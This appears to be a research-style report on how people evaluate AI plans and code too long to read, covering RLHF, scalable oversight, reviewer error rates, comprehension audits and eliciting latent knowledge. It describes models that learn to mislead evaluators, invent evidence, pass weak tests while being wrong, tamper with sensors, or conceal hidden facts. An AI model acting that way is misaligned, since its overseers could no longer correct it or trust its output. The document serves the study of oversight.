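# Human evaluation of AI-generated descriptions too large for people to fully comprehend

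## What people are asked to judge, and why they cannot take in the whole

In human evaluation of AI output, a person decides whether something an AI system has produced is correct, safe or wanted. Developers use these evaluations to train models, and people who use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) rely on them to stop harmful actions before they happen. Evaluation becomes difficult when the output is more than a person can fully understand. An AI system can write a plan, a forecast, a proof or a body of code faster than anyone can read it, and the result may depend on considerations the reader has never encountered. In this report, a description is any such output, and the judge is the person who evaluates it.

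Suppose an AI system writes a plan for rebuilding a national power grid. The plan and its predicted consequences run to 10 million words, and one judge has 40 hours to approve or reject it. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pools 190 studies and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. With that rate rounded to 240, the judge can read 240 × 60 × 40 = 576,000 words, about 6% of the total. Reading all of it would take 694 hours, or more than 17 working weeks.

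Even a fast reader would not get much further. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and at 300 a judge would still get through only 7% of the plan. Carver, a reading researcher whose work Brysbaert reviews, put scanning (hunting through a text for particular words) at 650 words a minute, at which the plan would take 256 hours. Carver's figures for closer reading are lower: 200 words a minute to prepare for a multiple-choice test and 138 to memorise. Brysbaert doubts that readers have such distinct speeds, so the slower figures are rough. Still, a judge who has to remember page 40 on reaching page 9,000 probably reads at closer to those speeds than to 240 words a minute.

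### Three ways of being too large

Length is the simplest obstacle, and paying for more expert time can overcome it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI-written legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers could check it, but at a prohibitive cost per contract. Eighteen engineers with 40 hours each could likewise read every word of the grid plan.

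The engineers might still not grasp the whole text. Suppose the fault is that a maintenance schedule takes a line out of service in January, while a load forecast thousands of pages away counts on that line. If the engineers divide the text at random, the same engineer gets both passages about one time in eighteen. A lone judge who reads a random 6% has roughly a 0.3% chance of seeing both. Some descriptions are too intricate to grasp even when they are short. A move in the board game Go takes a few characters to write down, yet Shah and colleagues use the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to illustrate output that a human overseer struggles to evaluate. They add that it may be impossible to state an AI's reasons briefly in words, because those reasons rest on statistical patterns in a large body of data.

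Some descriptions are never written out in full. A model can produce any part of such an implicit description on request, such as the switching schedule for one substation on one day in 2041, so the description's length has no practical limit. A judge reading day and night would need about 7,900 years to read a trillion words, and hiring more readers does not help much because there is no finished text to divide among them.

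### What a verdict covers

In the narrow sense, the grid plan describes actions, such as ordering particular transformers or closing a substation in March. The predicted outcome describes the world afterwards, including how many hours a year a rural hospital spends without power and what a household pays. A judge who sees only the actions has to forecast the outcome alone, while one who sees only the outcome has to trust that the actions lead there and that the account omits nothing important. Waiting for the actual outcome is a poor substitute for predicting it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that a person might judge economic policy by several years of growth, but that an AI system would learn very slowly from such feedback.

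Judges also have to decide whether a description is accurate and whether what it describes is desirable, often in a single verdict. The AI may well know better than the judge whether the hospital would lose power for nine hours a year, which is a question of fact. But whether nine hours is acceptable in exchange for lower bills depends on what people want. If a judge only answers "no", it is unclear whether they disbelieved the forecast or disliked the outcome. Christiano and colleagues keep a person in their training procedure partly because deciding what counts as a good answer usually takes both facts and values, and no external measure combines the two.

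### Why anyone asks a person

Training needs no human judge when a computer can score the result, as in a game of Go. Most useful tasks cannot be scored this way, so developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for them. After its initial training on text, a model does not reliably behave as its developers want. People could write good answers for it to imitate, but as Shah and colleagues explain, this is expensive and does not show which of two answers is better. Human raters therefore compare the model's own answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences, and then adjust the original model until its answers score highly with the reward model. RLHF depends on answers being easier to judge than to write.

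Training a model on human ratings also makes the rater's verdict its target. Reward models tend to favour longer answers, and Shah and colleagues suspect that tired raters may contribute by treating length as a sign of quality. Christiano and colleagues warn that an agent trained to maximise reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances. Raters are often paid per example, which rewards cutting corners. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a shortage of time, attention or care works like missing information, even when the rater has access to everything. The 94% that the grid judge does not read is therefore effectively hidden.

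People also judge actions that AI agents propose. Coding agents now execute code as well as suggest it, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, in which software classifies each proposed action and pauses the risky ones until a person approves or rejects them. In that study, the safest policy paused fewer actions than it could have, because reviewing routine requests used up the limited attention people needed for dangerous ones. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users must also pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's accuracy and foreseeing the consequences of its steps.

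Developers still rely on people despite these difficulties. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call human feedback critical for aligning AI systems with human values, though they treat fact-checking AI output as already hard for people.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight now refers to methods that use AI to help people supervise work they could not evaluate alone, but the term's meaning has shifted over the years. The 2023 survey *AI Alignment* traces it to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which discusses a robot that cleans an office. The owner cares about how satisfied they would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. They are competent to judge the work but don't have time to inspect it that closely after every training run. The robot therefore learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt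 is visible, and may learn to hide the dirt.

Two years later Christiano and colleagues took up tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where one person cannot understand enough of the material to judge an agent's behaviour. They proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into smaller ones for AI assistants to answer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. By 2025, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* used the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. The grid judge belongs to the earlier line of work, in which a person does the supervising.

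Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described this problem for plans in *Safe plan identification and verification* (2016). He imagined an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, who conveys each task through examples, instructions and answers to the AI's queries. This information must be enough for the AI to recognise outcomes in which it has done the task, and to find an acceptable plan for reaching one without bad side effects. It must also be enough for the user to verify, through further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

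Yudkowsky poses the problem but doesn't say how many questions the user would need to ask, or why the user should believe the answers when they come from the system whose plan is in doubt. If the grid judge spends five minutes on each question and its answer, 40 hours allow 480 questions, or about one for every 21,000 words.

### Short of time or short of ability

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) argued that the more central problem in scalable oversight is an AI that takes too many actions for people to investigate each one fully, even though a person could eventually understand any one of them given enough time. Discussions of scalable oversight usually focus instead on an AI whose actions have properties too subtle for humans to understand. When the limit is time, the purpose of AI help is to improve the oversight people can provide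 per hour of work.

Shlegeris distinguishes between low throughput, where a fixed budget yields too few good judgements, and high latency, where the judgements arrive too late. Evaluating the grid plan could involve both problems. A developer who wanted to train a model on verdicts on a thousand such plans, each read in full, would need 694,000 hours, close to 350 working years. A utility that wanted a verdict on just one plan, from one engineer, would wait four months while the agents meant to carry it out stood idle.

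Shlegeris grants that if checking one action would cost more than the whole project, it makes no practical difference whether an infinite budget would have been enough. The argument for attending to cases that are cheaper to check rests on a 2024 forecast that much of the danger comes from early powerful models that are not much smarter than people. That premise weakens as models pull further ahead of their judges. One practical suggestion holds up better. If strong models can learn from few examples, developers might do well to buy a few very expensive judgements instead of many cheap ones.

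In the comments under Shlegeris's post, a reader asked what it would even mean to understand an action, since a left turn by an AI solving a maze makes no sense apart from the route. One reply gave the example of an AI that submits a change to a body of code, where the reviewer can study the change, its tests and the record of what the AI did. Another narrowed the claim to require only that the judge know enough to tell how good a proposed answer to a subproblem is, not that they know the best answer. For the maze, a commenter replied, it is probably enough to judge where the AI ends up and what it took to get there, because nobody cares about the particular turns.

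People care about the individual steps in a grid plan because some determine which districts lose power during the rebuilding. Shlegeris's argument seems right for work that divides into parts a person can judge separately. It is weaker where the value of one part depends on another part thousands of pages away, because more reading time does not by itself enable one person to consider both parts together.

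### The full-understanding standard

Whatever shortcut a judge takes, their verdict within the reading budget (the text or time available for one judgement) should match the one they would reach if they fully understood the description. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) states this standard from the AI's point of view: "If the designers understood what I was doing, they would approve of it." Shah and colleagues ask for feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. The verdicts have to match on the descriptions an AI actually puts forward. Training pushes those descriptions towards whatever a hurried judge approves, so a good record on ordinary plans is weaker evidence than it seems.

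A judge can understand "all of the AI's reasons" and still miss relevant facts that the AI itself doesn't know. Shah and colleagues elsewhere describe an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out. A judge who knew only the reasons behind that decision would have approved it. Understanding the reasons protects against an AI that acts on knowledge the judge lacks, but catching a mistake caused by the AI's own ignorance requires facts about the line that the judge cannot get by inspecting the AI's reasoning.

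No one can observe the fully informed verdict either. In their experiments, Bowman and colleagues choose tasks at which specialists succeed and unaided people fail, and use the specialist's answer as a substitute for that verdict. This does not work for a 10-million-word plan, because no one is a specialist in all of it.

Philosophers have found a related difficulty in theories that equate a person's good with what that person would want if fully informed. Connie Rosati criticized these theories in a 1995 article, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness, a fully informed adviser would have to appreciate both from the inside. Rosati argued that someone so changeable might no longer have a settled personality on which to base a preference. The adviser might also care about things that don't matter to the actual person.

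Norlin replies that Rosati shows the idea is troublesome but not that it is impossible, and that the objections apply only if full information means everything there is to know. They might not apply if it means everything the person is *capable* of knowing. This change does little to help the grid judge, because the plan exceeds what one person is capable of knowing.

Besides more information, a theorist might give the idealised person other traits, and Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* lists intelligence, will-power, dispassion, empathy and consistency among them. A more dispassionate judge and a more empathetic one could easily disagree about the hospital's nine hours without power. Real reviewers already disagree. When people labelled the risk of 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement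 expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

How much this matters depends on the fault. If the plan sets a safety relay to trip at the wrong current, every fully informed version of the judge would reject the setting. But if the plan trades off the hospital's supply against household bills, fully informed versions of the judge might reach different verdicts, so there may be no single one that the hurried verdict should match.

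## How often people miss errors when they review long AI outputs themselves

Researchers can count a reviewer's mistakes only on tasks with known right answers, such as reading-comprehension questions or programs with a full set of tests. The most informative measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept as correct. Three experiments published since 2024 found rates between 30% and 70%, on outputs far shorter than the grid plan.

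### Reviewing against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. For a reading task, they hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each evaluator saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. At 240 words a minute, an evaluator could read about a fifth of a passage in that time.

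Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a stated problem. They could run the program and write their own tests.

The evaluators judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced each output. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one built from people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

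| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, while the share that were correct barely changed. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

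Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes nonsensical, while the later version produced plausible statistics. The later programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and they could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the later model's program passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

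Later work has cast doubt on what caused the change. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model for the reading task received none of the passages. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each, which in about 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. With so little chance to learn to answer correctly, it unsurprisingly learned to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model with a longer context, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore cannot be the whole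 explanation, and the original effect looks fragile.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that the reward model lacked the passage by design, to imitate a person who has no time to check a long reference. That fairly describes the grid judge, but it is a weaker defence of the paper's claim to have studied a standard training process. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback gives models some incentive to mislead. The dispute leaves the size of RLHF's effect uncertain, but it hardly affects the "before" figures. Evaluators accepted 30% to 47% of the models' wrong outputs before any RLHF.

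### Errors in a single line

People also miss errors in outputs short enough to read several times. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function's result is right. Each participant judged ten in a session of 45 to 60 minutes, with the function and a description of its purpose alongside. They recognised correct assertions 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

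One of the paper's examples shows how small such an error can be. A function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold. The assertion should avoid comparing a number with itself, but it also skips every pair of equal numbers. If the only close pair in a list is 3 and 3, the assertion rejects a correct result.

Plain-English explanations of the assertions did not improve the programmers' accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations lowered the odds of a correct judgement by about 40% compared with accurate ones. They also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation.

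Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar effect among people checking facts that an AI had extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the facts were deliberately false. Participants worked from the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an AI explanation of why the answer was appropriate. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. Accuracy with the paragraphs was about as good as with the full article, but participants who relied on the explanations caught fewer errors, so displays built on AI summaries may carry the same risk. This may be partly because people mistake good presentation for accuracy. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations.

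### Reviewing an agent's finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who give work to AI agents and then have to decide whether it is finished. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The interviewees checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the tool had been right several times. Some did this on purpose, while others realised it only later. One went back to careful checking after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

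In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, it wrote code with a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. In the last two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and run the code, write tests and question the agent, and they moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied.

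Participants readily noticed the visible failures but missed 43 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results (61%). In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round of tasks), so asking reviewers how sure they were would have revealed little about whether they had missed a defect.

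Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Of the 43 misses, 29 came from participants who never tested anything specific to the task's requirements. In six of these, participants relied on the automatic checks alone, and in 23 they did something generic, such as asking the agent to check its work. In another five misses, participants tested for a plausible but different fault. In five more, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise it, and in the last four they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

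A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive. Feedback may have helped more. After the researchers showed participants how their first-round solutions had turned out, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants chose better checks in the second round, though they did not check more often. Practice could explain some of the gain.

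The 61% is not a reliable general rate because the tasks were short, the researchers planted the defects, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

### The shortcuts experienced developers use

Professional developers face the same problem with larger systems and real deadlines. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers found agents' code harder to review than their own because they had not thought it through by writing it themselves. After asking for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts.

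Developers used four shortcuts to make the work manageable. Many judged the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it. They also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although several pointed out that this depends on the quality of the tests. Others skimmed the code, the agent's stated reasons and its summary of changes for anything odd. In areas they didn't know well, they tended to trust the agent. One developer, who had shipped a feature in the programming language Go only weeks after first hearing of the language, said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

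Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some are sensible. For example, a good test suite can find errors that no reader would. But each shortcut checks something easier than whether the work is right, and the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the same kind of check that these developers relied on. Similarly, an engineer who approves the grid plan's 50-page outline learns little about whether the detailed switching schedules follow it.

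One developer, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues on a larger system needed someone who knew exactly how the code behaved. The interviewees gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made review easier than it would be for an agent that works alone for a day.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people who delegate work to AI agents may also get worse at reviewing it over time, because they gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. It draws on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation gives operators less practice at the job, so they are least prepared for the rare moments when they must take over.

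The paper also describes a hypothetical feedback loop, which it does not measure. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its explanation reads smoothly, the developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it, and the next model writes plans that are smoother and easier to skim. Wen and colleagues found that programs were less readable after RLHF, which would fit a related pattern, though their training process was unusual.

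### More code than reviewers can discuss

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. No leading lab publishes figures on how well its staff understand that code, so Bodkin and colleagues looked at open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They counted the comments human reviewers left on proposed changes before the projects accepted them.

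In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per 1,000 lines of changed code. By June 2026, they were leaving 1.82 on changes with no detectable AI involvement and 1.44 on changes with detectable AI involvement. These figures exclude 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk.

Reviewers apparently kept working as these rates fell. They wrote about 18,000 comments on 4.5 million lines in an average month of early 2024, and about 37,000 comments on 21 million lines in June 2026. Comments doubled while the code under review grew almost fivefold. The 2026 data cover more projects, but the rate fell by a similar amount in projects that were active throughout.

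The share of changes that a person reviewed stayed near 80% for ordinary accounts without detectable AI use. For the bulk accounts, it fell from about half to 20%, though the fall was much smaller in projects that were active throughout.

Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to say, or may raise a concern in conversation instead. Automatically generated files count as changed lines even though few people would read them. Much AI assistance also can't be detected, which makes the comparison between AI and non-AI code less reliable. The data are good evidence that discussion per line has fallen, but weaker evidence that understanding has fallen too.

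### Examining the people instead of the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly with what they call comprehension audits. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or development work, study it without telling the team, and then call the people responsible for it to a meeting at short notice. The meeting would resemble a thesis examination and might last up to ninety minutes. The team could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. No one person would have to know everything, as long as each important aspect could be explained by someone on the team.

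The depth of understanding that auditors expect falls into three tiers:

- **Deep understanding** covers the architecture and design, how the implementation behaves, and the process the team followed.
- **Familiarity** covers the key findings and the analysis of results.
- **Limited understanding** is enough for the internal workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour, where the team need not know more than the industry does.

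The auditors would then give a pass, a conditional pass with required improvements, or a failure. After a failure, the team would have to pause development of the work and all releases, including internal ones, of any system that depends on it until the auditors verify that the team has corrected the shortcoming. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. A team could appeal, but the restrictions would normally stay in force during the appeal.

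Auditors could detect a widespread problem by examining only a sample of the work. If a share *p* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would.

The paper uses an invented case to show what an audit might add to ordinary review. A team leader explains that an automated system excludes unfinished experiments from its rankings, but the code fills in their missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished experiment could rank first. People had reviewed every change, and all the usual measures looked fine. An audit can establish that someone understands the work, but not that the work is right. In another invented case, an engineer discards an odd test result without a sound justification and still passes the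 audit, because the engineer understands what was done and can discuss it.

No lab has tried the scheme yet. Applying it to the grid plan would at least show whether anyone can explain how the maintenance schedule fits the load forecast.

### Short of time, short of knowledge, or too trusting

A reviewer can miss an error because they never reached it, could not recognise it, or saw no reason to look. Wen and colleagues' reading task is the clearest example of reviewers having too little time. More hours or more readers would help in that case, as would retrieving the relevant paragraphs for reviewers, as in Irons and colleagues' study. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. That gap overstates the benefit of extra time, because participants who found a defect also had to fix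 it.

Extra time helps reviewers less when they lack the relevant knowledge. In the same experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants who looked at evidence of a defect without recognising it probably needed expertise more than time. The remedy is to choose reviewers who know the subject and to maintain their skills, for instance by regularly having them work without AI, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends.

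Overtrust is harder to identify from reviewers' behavior. The 29 misses in which participants made no targeted check might reflect too much trust in the agent, but some of those participants may not have known what to test. A competent reviewer with enough time can still approve something because it looks finished, or because an AI adviser has confirmed what they already believed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists several countermeasures. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, and organisations could keep people who benefit from an approval out of the decision. Managers could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Planted errors show only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Those may differ from the errors that remain when an AI searches for outputs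 that pass review.

A rough calculation for the grid plan shows how much these remedies can differ in effect. Suppose the plan has one fault, contained in a single passage, and the judge reads a random 6% of the text. Suppose also that a judge who reaches the fault spots it 39% of the time, the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed silent defects. The chance of catching it is then 0.06 × 0.39, or about 2%. Perfect knowledge and vigilance would raise that only to 6%, while enough time to read everything would raise it to 39%. Lack of time is therefore the biggest limit for a plan of this length, but a judge who read every word would still miss the fault 61% of the time.

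## What a predicted outcome can hide even from a careful reader

Some faults may not appear in the text of the grid plan or its predicted outcome, so even a judge with unlimited time and perfect vigilance could miss them. Suppose the plan moves the rural hospital's electricity meter to a point behind the hospital's diesel generator. When the grid fails, the generator starts and the meter keeps recording a normal supply. If the predicted outcome consists of meter readings, the readings will all be accurate and will show a hospital that never loses power.

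*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes the general form of this problem. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report what it has worked out about events that people cannot observe for themselves.

### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A prediction model takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People look at the predicted footage and judge whether it is good. Another model learns to predict those judgements, and a search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage should score well. People only need to be able to see whether a diamond is on the pedestal, even if the actions are far too complicated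 for them to follow.

The search may find actions that stop a thief, but it may also find actions that swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, because the footage looks just as good. More cameras and more attentive viewers would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt they would be enough against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also think it unwise to keep adding sensors to guard against the system that is meant to protect the diamond.

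Their alternative is to question the prediction model itself. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the model must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. If people could ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get a truthful "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. Likewise, instead of relying on the meter, the grid judge could ask whether the hospital is getting power from the grid.

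### Two reporters with the same training score

Developers could add a component, called a reporter, that reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. People would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened, then hope it stays honest about scenes they cannot follow.

Such training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* puts the model's internal picture of the world into human terms, so its answer is a function of the model's internal state *z*. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the actions *a* and the predicted footage *v*, so its answer depends only on *a* and *v*.

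For instance, the model might track what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks only about where the diamond is. The translator would search those points, find the diamond in a thief's bag and answer "no", but the simulator would answer "yes" because the footage shows a diamond.

| Is the diamond still on the pedestal? | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
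| Simple scene, no theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simple scene, obvious theft | No | No | No |
| Complicated scene, hidden theft | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

The two reporters give different answers only about the hidden theft, and people cannot use it for training because they would label it wrongly. Both reporters score perfectly on the simple scenes, so training on those scenes does not favor the honest translator. Mistakes in the labels favor the simulator. If people mislabel 1% of 10,000 training questions, the translator is marked wrong on 100 of them, while a simulator that reproduces the mistakes is marked wrong on none.

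### Harder training questions

Christiano and colleagues tested possible solutions with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case where the method produces a dishonest reporter. One such case is enough to reject the method. They chose this strict standard because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with no time to develop another.

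In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 90 and 17 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer and is penalized. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, still scores perfectly, even though it would miss any attack that depends on physics no person knows.

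AI assistants could teach people that physics, which would let them label harder cases. The breaker answers that training a network may uncover regularities with less computation than any process that people can follow. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even one that only a machine could have found. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and people would again have to work out which of its parts refer to the things they care about.

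Christiano and colleagues concluded that neither debate nor amplification would solve the problem, even if both worked as intended. A judge with excellent AI assistants would understand much more than the grid judge does, but a reporter could learn to imitate the better-informed judge.

### What the prize entries achieved

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited others to propose solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Including 24 honourable mentions, the awards totalled $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the Center had listed so far, but it did not have to solve the problem. The Center raised a new counterexample or an unanswered objection to each main family of entries.

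Some entrants noticed that a hidden theft changes the translator's answer but not the simulator's, and suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could earn that reward by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers and describing a random world that fits the footage.

Sam Marks, one of the prize winners, proposed penalising sudden changes of answer. Suppose a robber commits a series of thefts, putting a false picture in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt the switch happens between two frames. The translator's answer is "stolen" every time, while the simulator's changes abruptly to "safe" on the tenth. However, a model might store its knowledge as sentences, where the small change of adding "not" reverses a fact, so honest answers would also change suddenly.

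Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with a task. A dishonest reporter could encode useful information in its wording or in its answers to questions on which people have no firm view.

These counterexamples describe models that could exist but that nobody had trained. They show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but not how often each would fail in practice.

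### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized part of the argument as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose an evaluator who rewards a model's answers judges every training case correctly but would misjudge some case outside the training set. An honest model and a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict then receive the same reward in training. If the training method does not favor one model over another that performs equally well, it may produce either one. A second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs as well as possible in training imitates the evaluator.

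The first theorem shows only that training *may* produce the wrong model. It covers methods that depend on behaviour alone, so it would not apply to a method that inspects the model's internal workings or makes honest models easier for training to find. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes the case where the model has no concept of a diamond.

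Experiments in uncovering hidden facts have been more successful than the theory might suggest. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying they knew it. An AI auditor then tried to discover the fact. Tools that read the models' internal states made the auditor more successful, though other techniques worked better.

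*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Qwen3 models, whose training had taught them to conceal what they knew about politically sensitive topics. Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it and training it further on honest answers were among the most effective ways to recover the facts. In both studies the researchers could tell when a technique had worked because they already knew the hidden facts, whereas the grid judge has no answer key.

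In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) labelled each training example with the quality of its evaluator, then asked the model to answer as if for an excellent evaluator. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how gullible the evaluator was labelled as being. With the label set to zero gullibility, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Six of nine training runs produced the effect.

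The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in its prize results, and worried that a model would behave badly when given a label that no real evaluator could have produced. This experiment is a mild test of that worry. Training rewarded truth more than flattery whenever the label was below 1, so the zero label extended a pattern from training. The test is also mild because people can check one-digit sums themselves.

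Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, asked in 2022 why the problem was so hard to demonstrate if it was serious. His team had compared the flaws a model could detect in its own answers with the flaws it would point out. The gap was surprisingly small, though it did not shrink in larger models. By 2026 he had written in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He also told Transformer, an AI news outlet, that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models were not yet really superhuman.

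### Searching for a plan that passes

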